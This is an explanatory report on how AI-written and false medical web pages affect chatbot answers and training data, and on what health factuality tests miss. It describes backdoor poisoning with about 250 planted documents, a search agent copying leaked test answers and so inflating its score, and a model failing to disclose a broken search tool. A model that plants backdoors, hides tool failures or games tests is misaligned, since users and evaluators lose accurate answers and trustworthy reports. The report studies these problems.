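Near-identical answers can be correct. Druck and Smith left out questions with one correct answer because a model should answer those the same way every time. Even on whether magnesium helps sleep, ten answers that all described the evidence as weak would be better than ten that disagreed.

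For health information, losing content is a greater concern than repeating it. In the simulations, items that appeared in only a few of the early answers usually dropped out, and even those that appeared in all ten disappeared 7% to 10% of the time. Nine runs of one question settled on different lists, so which items survived depended partly on chance. If the same thing happened with medical answers, a rare but serious side effect that only some replies mentioned could disappear from all of them, and a supplement that a few replies happened to recommend could become a standard recommendation. Nobody has tested this in the simulations, and collapse might work differently for subjects where models have firmer knowledge.

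The set-up also makes collapse easier than it would be on the live web, because no one else publishes anything new during a simulation and every added article answers exactly the question the model will be asked again. Druck and Smith do not claim that commercial systems are already collapsing. Search companies could slow the process by filtering out near-duplicates or AI-generated pages, though even one article missed by a detector might start it. A more varied set of results would help only where other relevant pages exist, and in a data void there may be none.

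## What happens to models trained on such pages

Language models learn from web pages, so bad pages can affect a model's answers even when it doesn't search the web. Training on AI-generated text can make a model lose uncommon knowledge, and training on false text can teach it errors. Developers can largely prevent this loss by keeping human-written text in the training data, although knowledge of rare conditions may still fade. Errors are harder to keep out. Open collections of training text hold tens of thousands of pages that support debunked medical claims, and in one experiment models became more harmful when false text made up only 0.001% of their training data.

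### From web page to training data

Suppose a content farm publishes an article claiming that shilajit is safe to take with sertraline. The article has to get through several stages before it can influence a model's training:

1. Crawling. Software downloads the page. Many developers start from Common Crawl, which has collected web pages since 2007.
2. Filtering. The developer's software discards pages that look like spam, contain obscene language or have very little text.
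3. Deduplication. Software compares the remaining pages and drops copies, though reworded ones may get through, as they can in Google's index.
4. Training. The model predicts each next token of the text, and software adjusts it slightly to make the right token more likely.

None of these stages normally includes a check of whether the claim about shilajit is true. A single article has little effect, though. Dolma, an open training dataset, contains 2.3 trillion tokens, so an article of 1,000 tokens would make up about one part in 2.3 billion of it.

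How well a model learns a fact depends heavily on how many documents repeat it. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, tested this with abbreviations from doctors' notes. Models were more likely to interpret an abbreviation correctly the more often it appeared with its meaning in the training data (rank correlations of 0.56 to 0.72). "AVSS" appeared with its meaning, "afebrile, vital signs stable", in only about 12 documents in the Dolma collection and in none from two other collections. Of the models tested on it, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose training data is not public, got it right. Larger models did better on rare terms.

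### How rare conditions disappear

Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. Shumailov and colleagues brought it to wide attention in *Nature* in 2024. Part of the cause is sampling.

Suppose one document in every thousand mentions a certain rare condition, and a developer trains a model on 1,000 documents picked at random. Each document has a 0.999 chance of not mentioning the condition, so the chance that none of them does is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A model trained only on a sample that omits the condition cannot pass on information about it, so no later model will learn about it if each is trained only on the output of the one before.

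A condition that survives one round of training can still disappear in the next. The table assumes that each model learns from 1,000 documents and accurately reproduces how often each condition appears in them. The first model learns from documents written by humans, and each later model learns from documents written by the model before it.

| Models trained | Chance of loss, one mention per thousand | Chance of loss, ten mentions per thousand |
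|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| 2 | 53% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 73% | 4% |
| 10 | 84% | 18% |

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, proved a more general version of this pattern, in which the time a model takes to forget a word grows roughly in line with the number of times the word occurred in the original text. The number of mentions therefore matters more than their share. In a sample of a million documents, a condition mentioned once per thousand documents would appear about 1,000 times, and the chance of missing it would be practically zero. A common topic such as diabetes is safe from this kind of loss, while a drug interaction that only three web pages describe is at risk.

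Sampling can also distort numbers. Suppose each model learns the usual dose of a supplement from 100 pages written by the previous model, and the doses follow a bell curve. The result from Suresh and colleagues implies that the spread would shrink to almost nothing after roughly 100 rounds. Shumailov and colleagues had shown that the average drifts from its true value in the meantime. Later models would then all recommend nearly the same dose, which could be wrong.

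Shumailov and colleagues also repeatedly trained a small language model on its own output, starting from Wikipedia text. According to *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), the model's error on real text rose at first, then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Later versions produced some text that the original model would never have written.

### What changes when human text stays in

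These simulations delete all the human text after the first round, but in practice older text remains on the web when developers train a new model. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two situations. They trained small language models on a collection of simple children's stories, then had each model write a new collection of the same size. The new stories replaced the old ones in one version of the experiment and were added to all the earlier stories in the other.

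Replacing the original stories with synthetic ones made the models steadily worse, whereas adding synthetic stories to the originals did not increase the models' error and sometimes reduced it. This held for every model size tested, from 9 million to 125 million parameters. The larger amount of data did not explain the difference, because models trained on equally large collections of purely synthetic stories still got worse, though more slowly.

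For a simple statistical model that fits a straight-line relationship, the researchers could calculate the effect exactly. If E is the error of the first model, then after n rounds:

- replacing the data gives an error of n × E;
- replacing it with ever larger synthetic collections gives about (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) × E;
- adding to it gives at most (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E.

After 100 rounds, the three sums come to 100, about 5.2 and at most 1.64 times the original error. The third never exceeds 1.65 times that error, no matter how many rounds follow, because older data dilutes the mistakes in each new batch.

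The experiment used very small models, and its "real" stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A stable average error can also hide the loss of detail. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran a similar test with pictures of faces, keeping the original pictures in the training data preserved major differences such as gender, but the models no longer seemed to produce glasses and accessories. A rare disease is more like the glasses than like gender. If text about rare conditions made up 1% of a test and a model's error on it doubled, the average error would rise by only 1%.

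Developers also cannot always train on all the data they have. In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) let human and synthetic data accumulate but trained each model on a fixed-size sample. Performance declined gradually, without the sharp drop that occurs when new synthetic data replaces the earlier data.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), however, warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause model collapse. Researchers disagree partly because they define the term differently. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Some researchers use the term for any increase in error, others only for an error that grows without limit, so two groups have looked at the same graph and disagreed about whether it showed a collapse.

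Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a catastrophic collapse is unlikely. Several of them also worked on the two experiments that support this view, so the three papers are not independent. But models have become far more capable since 2022 while AI text has spread across the web, which is hard to reconcile with a general collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues are much less confident about rare information. They expect some of it to be lost, but consider it unclear how much and how quickly.

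### Tests on medical records

The most detailed medical evidence concerns hospital records. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, trained a model on real clinical text and had it write synthetic records. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model only on those records, and repeated the process for four synthetic generations.

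The vocabulary of radiology reports shrank from 12,078 different words to about 200. By the fourth generation, the sampled reports no longer mentioned masses, nodules or fractures, though they still mentioned common diagnoses such as pneumonia. The number of different medical terms also fell in a separate set of 790 clinical notes.

| Text | Different medical terms |
|---|---|
| Real notes | 656 |
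| First synthetic generation | 464 |
| Second | 379 |
| Third | 303 |
| Fourth | 222 |

The first generation alone lost 29% of the terms. Missing findings can be dangerous because the reports still read smoothly. The rate of false reassurance, where a report sounded reassuring although the model had missed a life-threatening problem, tripled to 40%. Physicians who did not know the documents' source judged them clinically useless after two generations.

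A larger vocabulary can be misleading too. When the researchers used Qwen3-8B, a newer and larger model, on notes about glaucoma patients, the number of different words more than tripled. Most of the growth came from irrelevant text, and the terms that distinguish types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent.

*Clinical Model Autophagy* argues that such training biases a model's picture of the human body towards "healthy" or "normal", because language models favour the most common wording. Consistent with this, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that their models deteriorated faster when set to choose likely words more often.

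He and colleagues tested the worst case, in which nobody checks the records and no real ones remain. Producing more synthetic records did not prevent the damage, but mixing in real records and filtering for quality preserved much of the diversity. Hospital notes also differ from web pages, because content farms target obscure search phrases and could make an unusual pairing such as shilajit and sertraline more common in the training data. A model would then be less likely to forget the pairing and more likely to learn whatever the farms had written about it.

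### False claims already in the training data

Jia and colleagues searched open training collections for 12 disputed or debunked medical claims by finding documents in which a claim's two key terms, such as "vaccines" and "autism", appeared close together. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then judged whether each document in a sample supported the claim, opposed it or did neither. These are some of their estimates for Dolma, one of the collections.

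| Claim | Documents in support | Share of documents taking a side that support it |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines cause autism | 46,000 | 31% |
| Ivermectin treats Covid-19 | 27,000 | 30% |
| Gerson therapy, a strict diet regime, treats cancer | 7,200 | 52% |
| Fluoride causes cancer | 5,000 | 61% |
| Magnet therapy relieves arthritis | 330 | 66% |

Most of the supporting documents came from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles. People must have written many of them. C4, another of the collections, predates ChatGPT, yet 95% of its documents that took a side on magnet therapy supported it.

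The researchers then asked four general-purpose models about each claim. When they asked whether there was any evidence for it, 10% of the answers supported the claim. When the question assumed that the claim was true, as in "How does chelation therapy treat cancer?", 31% did. With 12 claims and four models, these percentages are only about 5 and 15 answers. The models were also small by current standards.

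A claim's share of support predicted the models' errors better than the number of supporting documents did. The fluoride and magnet therapy claims had the highest shares of support across the collections, and none of the three models with known training data denied either claim. Far more pages supported the vaccine claim, but even more opposed it, roughly 100,000 in Dolma.

This is a greater problem for obscure products. Doctors and journalists have spent years rebutting the claim about vaccines, but hardly anyone rebuts a claim about a new supplement. If two sound pages warn against taking shilajit with sertraline and eight AI articles call the pairing safe, 80% of the pages make the false claim. The "AVSS" result suggests that ten pages might be too few to teach a model anything, but if a model did learn from them, most of what it learned from would be wrong.

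### Falsehoods planted on purpose

In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues at New York University added AI-written medical falsehoods to the Pile, a popular open training collection, to measure how such text affects models trained on it. TechSpot reports that the falsehoods covered subjects including general medicine and neurosurgery. The researchers trained models on the corrupted data, and clinicians judged whether the models' answers were harmful without knowing which model had produced each one.

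According to NYU Langone, New York University's medical centre, the risk of harm rose significantly when false text made up as little as 0.001% of the training data. Corrupted models scored about as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those scores would not have detected the problem.

The 0.001% is a share of all the training text, most of which has nothing to do with medicine. In a collection the size of Dolma, it would be 23 million tokens, or 23,000 articles of 1,000 tokens each. If the 46,000 Dolma documents that link vaccines to autism are about that long, they already exceed that share. Most models still reject the claim when asked about the evidence, presumably because of the opposing documents and later training. A percentage alone is therefore not enough to predict whether a model will repeat a falsehood.

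A larger experiment suggests that the percentage of planted documents in training data can also be a misleading measure of risk. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The planted documents created a "backdoor", which changes a model's behaviour only when a particular trigger appears in its input. About 250 documents were enough at every model size. The larger models were trained on more clean data, which made the planted share much smaller but did not protect them.

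Souly and colleagues found that the number of documents mattered more than their share of all the training data, whereas Jia and colleagues found that the balance of support mattered more than the number of documents. These results are compatible because a trigger appears almost nowhere outside the planted documents, so nothing in the clean data contradicts them, while thousands of accurate pages contradict a false claim about vaccines. Few pages contradict a false claim about a little-known supplement, so it may behave more like a trigger. This is plausible but untested, since the study did not include medical claims.

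Planted text also differs from careless text because its author chooses one message and repeats it, and may design the pages to get past filters. An unchecked content farm makes scattered mistakes. If 100 articles each give a different made-up maximum dose of magnesium, the training data gives little support to any one number. The planting experiments therefore probably overstate the effect of the same amount of careless text.

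Careless errors can still be consistent across pages. Content farms that use the same language model may publish the same mistake, and copying between farms spreads it further. Supplement sellers claim on nearly all of their pages that the product works, without needing to coordinate. Their sales copy may therefore affect training more like planted text than like random error, even though they are trying to attract customers and have no interest in training data.

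### The disease that did not exist

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg and colleagues invented an eye condition called bixonimania. Its supposed symptoms were sore eyes and discoloured eyelids, which they attributed to blue light from screens. They published two blog posts about it, as well as two papers on a preprint server, where papers appear without peer review.

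Anyone who read the bixonimania papers could have spotted the hoax. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the funders included the Galactic Triad, and one paper stated that it was entirely made up. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot still called the condition "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of the questions named bixonimania, but others only described discoloured eyelids and blue light.

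*Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes, then cited one of the fake papers. The peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* published the study in November 2024 and retracted it in March 2026. The notice, *Retraction* (2026), gives three irrelevant references as the reason, one of them to "a fictitious disease". The researchers disagreed with the decision.

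People often cite the case as proof that false pages corrupt training data. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that the plan was to get the word into Common Crawl and from there into the models. But she also said that chatbots take in real-time information from the internet.

Live search explains the April 2024 answers better than training does. Developers usually stop collecting training data months before they release a model, but the first blog post appeared in mid-March and the first preprint in late April. The hoax also consisted of only four documents, and most models had failed to learn "AVSS" from about a dozen. A search engine needs only one page that matches an unusual word, and bixonimania was a complete data void.

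A chatbot could also have guessed its answer. Someone who asks what bixonimania is implies that it exists, and a model might build an answer from the rest of the question. Guessing cannot explain cases where a chatbot gave the invented name in response to symptoms alone.

Training could have contributed to later answers, since the pages stayed online long enough for newer models to learn from them. A few tests would distinguish between the two routes.

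| Test | Result if training carried the claim | Result if live search carried it |
|---|---|---|
| Turn web search off | The chatbot still names the condition | The chatbot no longer names it |
| Use a model whose training data ended before March 2024, with search on | The chatbot does not name it | The chatbot names it |
| Hide the hoax pages from the search tool | The chatbot still names it | The chatbot no longer names it |

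No published test of this kind was found. Running one would now require old versions of the models, because many news pages now explain that bixonimania is a hoax. Several chatbots began giving corrected answers after *Nature* reported on the experiment in April 2026.

A search company can remove a low-quality page from its results within days, which should improve answers that draw on those results. If a model has already learned from the page, its developer may have to correct the model through further training.

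### Filters, trusted sources and further training

Developers can try to remove bad pages before training, but they need different filters to preserve variety and to keep out falsehoods. An AI-text detector, despite its errors, could help preserve variety by limiting the amount of synthetic text. It would do little against falsehoods, because it checks only whether AI wrote the text.

Jia and colleagues report that conventional filters for web text screen for profanity and hate speech, while methods for finding subtle medical falsehoods remain "under-explored". Filters can also remove useful material. Jia and colleagues cite an earlier study of C4 that found filtering had disproportionately excluded certain groups of documents, some of them about health.

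Excluding whole types of site is easier than checking claims, but it has similar drawbacks. Commercial health sites and personal blogs contained many of the false claims in Dolma. But commercial sites supplied 48% of the documents that used "inh" for inhalation, and blogs supplied 36% of those that used "trach" for tracheotomy. Filtering out both kinds of site would make a model worse at reading doctors' notes.

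Developers usually train models on trusted medical text, such as research papers, by giving a general model extra training, which does not erase what it learned earlier. In tests by Jia and colleagues, these medical models supported false claims in 17% of their answers to direct questions, compared with 10% for the general models. On questions that assumed the claim was true, the medical models did slightly better, at 27% against 31%. The tests covered only 12 claims, so neither difference is firm, but they showed no sign of a large benefit from the medical training. Trusted collections also contain errors, as the *Cureus* paper shows.

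A date cut-off is the simplest way to keep AI text out of training data. Text from before ChatGPT is nearly all human, and Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the leading developers have already collected plenty of it. Continuing to train on it protects variety well. But a model trained only on old text would miss recent research, and old text also contains falsehoods. The C4 dataset has nothing about Covid-19, and of its documents that took a side on a link between fluoride and cancer, three-quarters supported it.

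Post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a chatbot, can teach the model to reject common myths. The models that Jia and colleagues tested had all had some post-training, which may help explain why they denied 85% of the false claims when asked about the evidence. They denied only 54% when the question assumed that the claim was true, so what they had learned did not carry over well to different wording. Post-training data needs protection too, because Souly and colleagues found that documents planted in it had the same effect.

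Another option is to check answers after the model has written them. Alber and colleagues compared answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships, and caught 91.9% of the harmful content from corrupted models. The method doesn't require knowing what was in the training data. It would probably work least well on new products and unusual combinations, which the database may not include.

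### What developers disclose

Outsiders can check training data only when the developer publishes it. Jia and colleagues could search Dolma, the training data for the OLMo models, because the developers released it, but they had to list the training data of Llama 3.1, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as unknown. Meta has disclosed how much text it used, from 1.4 trillion tokens for the first Llama models to 15 trillion for Llama 3, but outsiders cannot tell from these totals how many tokens came from supplement shops.

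We found no public account of how any leading developer filters false medical claims, or of how much AI-generated health text remains after filtering. Developers may be doing more than they reveal, and publishing the details of a filter could help people evade it. They could still report how many pages on a sample of medical claims survived filtering, and what share of those pages supported false claims. Until they do, outsiders can judge the models only by their answers, and Alber and colleagues showed that a model can absorb medical falsehoods without scoring lower on the usual tests.

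## What factuality tests miss

Developers test how often their AI systems get facts right, but the usual tests would barely detect an increase in bad health pages on the web, because most are run without search or with sources already supplied. In tests with live search, bad pages can affect the results, but their effect can't be separated from that of other changes.

### What each kind of test holds fixed

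| Kind of test | What the tester fixes | What is scored | Could a polluted web change the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book, such as SimpleQA | The question, with search off | Whether a short answer is right | Only through training data |
| Faithfulness, such as FACTS Grounding | The question and a document | Whether the document supports the answer | Hardly, because the document stays the same |
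| Physician-written scoring guide, such as HealthBench and NOHARM | The case and the guide | Points for sound advice, minus points for harmful advice | Through training data, or directly if search is on |
| Live search, such as an audit of AI Overviews | The question | The answer, its sources or both | Yes |

OpenAI's SimpleQA consists of short questions with one correct answer each. On a revised version, SimpleQA Verified, Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1%, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Google DeepMind (2025). *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on an Anthropic report, gives 70.2% for Claude Mythos Preview. Bad pages could lower these scores only by getting into the training data. Even then, the damage might not show. In the New York University experiment, models trained on medical falsehoods still did well on standard tests.

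*ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 scoring criteria for the 5,000 conversations in OpenAI's HealthBench. A newer version, HealthBench Professional, covers questions from clinicians. According to *MDIA* (2026), OpenAI selected its 525 cases, written by physicians from 50 countries, from 15,079 conversations. Some of the original HealthBench questions test how well a model handles uncertainty, so a model can earn some credit for expressing doubt. *GAPS* (2025) objects that nothing formally ties the criteria to the strength of the medical evidence.

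*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measures potential harm using cases based on real requests for advice that doctors had sent to specialists, with details altered to protect patients.

1. They selected 100 cases from ten specialties and made ten variants of each, with changes that should not affect the advice.
2. Eight language models suggested possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 4,249 actions.
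3. Three physicians rated each action on a nine-point scale from clearly harmful to clearly beneficial.
4. Software compared each AI system's advice with the rated actions. A system could lose points by recommending a harmful action or by leaving out an important one.

The share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across 20 recent language models and four search-based tools for clinicians. Doing nothing would have carried that potential in 37% of cases. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors.

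The four clinical tools had the lowest error rates, but they search reference sources such as medical articles and guidelines, which are unlikely to include a supplement shop's website. Their results therefore do not show that searching the web makes health answers safer. The researchers also did not score the tools' citations.

A scoring guide can only penalise errors that its writers anticipated. NOHARM's measure of correct recommendations counts only advice that matches a rated action. If a model learned about a useless supplement from a content farm, and none of the eight models had suggested it, recommending it might not lower the model's score.

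### What companies report about health

Developers publish test results for new models in reports called system cards or model cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains the most detailed health results found.

| Test (score out of 100) | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |

On HealthBench Professional, OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000, because longer answers have more chances to earn points. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which lowered its score by about 3.5 points from 68.2. OpenAI believes the original HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling", beyond which higher scores would be little evidence of real improvement.

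OpenAI does not specify whether the model could search during these tests or during its test on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. A separate test gives the model a task that needs search while the search tool is broken, and measures how often its response fails to disclose the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra at the highest reasoning setting. This test does not cover what happens when search works but returns a bad page.

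Small details of a test's set-up can affect its results. OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores 19 days after publishing the card because it had configured the tests wrongly. *MDIA* reports that OpenAI's public testing code gives the model only the user's last message, although the scoring guides are written for a model that has seen the whole conversation. *MDIA* also points to a possible conflict of interest when a company that sells models creates the test.

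A reader's comment on Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 quotes scores for Mythos 5 of 62.7% on HealthBench and 66.0% on HealthBench Professional. The comment does not mention the search setting or any length adjustment, so the scores may not be comparable with OpenAI's.

The figures we found for Google cover general knowledge. Gemini 3 Pro scored 68.8% on FACTS, a set of tests from Google DeepMind. Its error rate was 55% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's on the part that uses search and 35% lower on the closed-book part. The improvement with search is encouraging, but a search score depends on the pages available as well as the model. We found no health score clearly measured with search on for a current model from any of the three companies.

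OpenAI has also monitored real conversations, which can include answers based on web pages. Dataconomy reports that the rate of health responses flagged for factuality problems fell by 71% in two months. Without the starting rate, readers can't tell whether it fell from, say, 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%. The figure is also less useful if the monitoring misses false claims that the model copied accurately from bad pages.

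### Four blind spots

Many tests of retrieval use a collection that contains only reliable pages. *Healthier LLMs* (2026), for example, used 7,929 multiple-choice questions based on 687 UK government documents on public health, and the system searched 5,358 passages from those same documents. Software wrote each question from a single passage, so the answer was always in the collection, with no content-farm pages competing against it. Such a test can show whether a system finds and correctly interprets official guidance, but not whether it would select that guidance over a supplement shop's page.

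**Faithfulness to a false page.** Suppose a model receives an article that calls shilajit safe to take with sertraline. An answer that repeats this would get full marks on a faithfulness test, while one that adds a warning missing from the article might lose marks. In the experiment by Amirshahi and colleagues, models that saw a harmful page had to contradict it to answer correctly, so their correct answers would tend to fail a faithfulness test and their wrong ones would tend to pass.

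Faithfulness is still useful to measure, because readers need to know whether a link supports the claim beside it. But it has to be reported separately from accuracy, because *Does the Citation Matter?* found that the two were unrelated in the Google AI Overviews it examined.

Test writers need answers they can mark, so they favour questions that medicine has already settled. These questions usually have the most good pages, so bad pages make up a smaller share of the total. Amirshahi and colleagues kept only questions for which they had at least one helpful and one harmful page, which left 22 of 46 questions about Covid-19 and 27 of 35 about general health. The rule made sense for their comparison, but it excludes any data void where no helpful page exists.

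Their questions also had only two correct answers, that the treatment works or that it does not. For many new supplements, the correct answer is that nobody knows. Standard tests also contain few questions from ordinary patients, according to research cited in *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026).

Nobody can repeat these tests under the same conditions, so a change in scores is hard to explain. The Northwestern researchers collected their AI Overviews between 16 and 18 September 2026. If someone asked the same questions in December and accuracy fell by three points, the cause might be bad pages, a change to Google's model or ranking, or good sites blocking its crawlers. Wu and colleagues had a milder version of this problem when they tested some clinical products by hand in April and May and through automated access in May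 and June. The products scored lower by hand, and the researchers caution that the different dates may have contributed.

To separate these causes, a tester would need to save both the answers and the pages the system retrieved, including those it read but did not cite.

### When bad results cancel the benefit of search

The figures from the harmful-document experiment give a rough idea of how many bad results it would take to make search worse than no search. On neutrally worded general health questions, GPT-5 was right 98.7% of the time with one helpful page, 43.4% with one harmful page and 81.6% with no page. If a share h of questions retrieves only a harmful page and the rest retrieve only a helpful one, then:

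accuracy = 98.7 × (1 − h) + 43.4 × h = 98.7 − 55.3h

| Share of questions with a harmful page (h) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 98.7% |
| 10% | 93.2% |
| 20% | 87.6% |
| 31% | 81.6%, the same as with no search |
| 50% | 71.1% |

If search returned harmful pages for one question in ten, it would still raise accuracy by more than 11 percentage points. A company that tested its system with search on and off would see that gain and might not notice the 5.5 points lost to bad pages.

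The calculation assumes that:

- the model reads exactly one page per question
- every page is either helpful or harmful
- harmful pages are no more common for difficult questions than for easy ones
- real pages influence the model as much as those in the experiment did.

Live systems usually read several pages, and a helpful page can prevent some of the errors that a harmful one would cause. Many pages also don't answer the question. If those pages leave accuracy at the no-search level, the break-even point stays at 31% of the pages that do answer it.

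The break-even point is also very uncertain and could be anywhere between 4% and 58%, given the margin of error around the no-search score. For Covid-19 questions, where harmful pages did less damage, the same calculation gives a break-even point of 58%.

The other models in the experiment had quite different break-even points on general health.

| Model | No page | Helpful page | Harmful page | Break-even share |
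|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 98.2% | 37.7% | 15% |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.6% | 93.9% | 38.3% | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 98.7% | 43.4% | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.4% | 97.4% | 36.0% | 44% |
| Phi-4 | 66.7% | 96.5% | 34.8% | 48% |
| DeepSeek R1, 32B version | 63.0% | 92.6% | 33.7% | 50% |

The models that were most accurate without search had the least to gain from it, so a smaller share of harmful pages was enough to cancel the gain. If a newer model was right 95% of the time on its own but responded to pages as GPT-5 did, search would stop helping once about 7% of pages were harmful. Better models could therefore become more vulnerable in this sense, unless they also learn to reject bad pages.

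An average can hide the questions where search does harm. Suppose 90% of questions are well covered and search returns a harmful page for 2% of them, while the other 10% fall into data voids and search returns one for 60% of them. By the formula, accuracy would be 97.6% on the well-covered questions and 65.5% in the voids, for an overall score of 94.4%. On a test made up only of settled, well-covered questions, the model would score 97.6% and the problem would not show up. Comparing search with no search is harder for the voids, because the model's own answers are probably less accurate on those subjects too.

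### When the test answers are online

Web pages can also inflate a test score. Many test questions and their answers are on the web, so a model with search can find the answer instead of working it out. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in systems that search repeatedly before answering. In one case, Tongyi Deep Research found the answer to a medical question on Chegg, a homework-help site, and adopted it in place of its own reasoning.

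The researchers looked for three signs of leakage: search results that led to test materials, pages with the question, and pages with both the question and the answer. They tested Tongyi Deep Research on six sets of medical and scientific questions. On MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions, it found the answer online for 507 of 2,089 questions, or 24%. On MedXpertQA, a newer set, it did so for 23 of 2,450, or 1%. Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from another exam-based test, MedQA.

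Tongyi's accuracy on MedMCQA rose from 72.5% without search to 87.3% with it, and leaked answers explain only part of the gain. Tongyi was right more than 95% of the time when it found the answer, and 84.4% of the time when search results pointed to test materials but it found neither the question nor the answer. If the leaked questions were otherwise as difficult as the others, the leaks added roughly three points to the overall score.

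Wang and colleagues estimate that leakage inflated the score by up to 4%. That figure appears to come from a set of 149 very difficult biology and chemistry questions, on which the system scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on the questions with no sign of leakage. But the system found an explicit answer for only three of the 149, which could add at most two points. Chance or differences in difficulty may account for the rest of the gap.

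Bad pages lower a factuality score measured with live search, and leaked test answers raise it, so a steady score could hide an increase in both. The researchers recommend keeping test materials out of the system's reach, recording every search and page visit, and using private or newly written questions.

*LiveMedBench* (2026) regularly turns recent online medical discussions into new test cases. Most of the 38 models it tested did worse on cases that appeared after their training data ended. Some models' training data may have included the older cases, but the newer cases could also require more recent medical knowledge.

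### A test for contaminated sources

A better test would measure how a system's answers change as bad pages become more common, while everything else stays the same. It could work as follows:

1. Medical experts choose some well-covered questions and some data-void questions, such as unusual pairings of a supplement with a medicine. They decide what the evidence supports, with "nobody knows" as a possible answer.
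2. The testers collect pages for each question and save fixed copies. Experts label each page as accurate, inaccurate or unclear, and the testers separately record whether a person or an AI wrote it.
3. The testers build several versions of each collection, for example with 0%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 75% inaccurate pages. The number of pages stays the same.
4. The AI system searches each version and answers the question several times. It also answers with search off.
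5. Graders give separate scores for the choice of sources, the answer and the doubt it expresses.

Recording authorship separately from accuracy matters because most existing measures of contamination count AI text. The testers could check whether authorship alone has any effect by replacing accurate human-written pages with accurate AI-generated ones. They could then measure the effect of errors by replacing the accurate AI-generated pages with inaccurate ones.

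The experiment by Yu and colleagues, which did not use health questions, shows why a single score is not enough. With the keyword ranker BM25, deliberately false pages made up 19% of the top ten results at the highest level of contamination but only 0.5% of the citations. A test that checked only citations would have found few false pages, yet the share of correct answers was 2.6 percentage points lower than with no false pages. With 1,000 questions, that drop could be partly due to chance. If it is real, the false pages may have influenced the answers without being cited, or pushed out better pages.

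Their experiment also enlarged the collection from 10 pages per question to 30 as contamination increased. Keeping the number fixed would model a data void better, because each new bad page would replace a good one.

Another part of the design comes from Amirshahi and colleagues, who used health questions and pages that human assessors had already judged. But in most of their tests, the model received a fixed set of documents and could not search for better ones.

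A third experiment, *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026), tests whether AI systems that search the web endorse claims from manipulated content, including claims about supplements. An answer counts as an endorsement if it presents a product as effective, safe or worth using, even if it adds "consult your doctor". This rule is sensible because readers can't learn from a stock warning that the evidence is weak.

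The same rules put an answer that never mentions the product in the same category as one that states there is no evidence for it. For someone who asked about shilajit, only the second answer is useful. A separate score for doubt would distinguish the two. It should also penalise unnecessary doubt, or a system could score well by calling every treatment uncertain.

### Cost and realism

Checking the pages would be the largest expense. A test with 400 questions and ten pages for each would need 4,000 expert checks, which would cost $240,000 at $60 a page, the price used earlier for a pharmacist's review. A smaller test would be cheaper but might miss important changes. With accuracy near 80%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points for 400 questions, compared with about 15 for 27 questions.

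Testers could reduce the work of expert review by creating each false page from a checked one and changing only the key claim, which would leave one sentence to review. The two pages would also have the same style and keywords. This would avoid a weakness of the NAVER experiment, where the false pages differed from the others in more than accuracy. But edited pages might not resemble what content farms publish, so the test should also include some real content-farm pages.

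Grading is easier to automate. Five versions of the collection and three attempts at each question would produce 6,000 answers per system, too many for physicians to read. In NOHARM, the automated grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another (kappa of 0.80 against 0.78). But *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* cites a study in which different models hardly agreed on absolute scores. NOHARM's grader had a narrower task, matching advice to a list of actions. Graders for the new test should likewise answer specific questions, such as whether the reply calls the combination safe.

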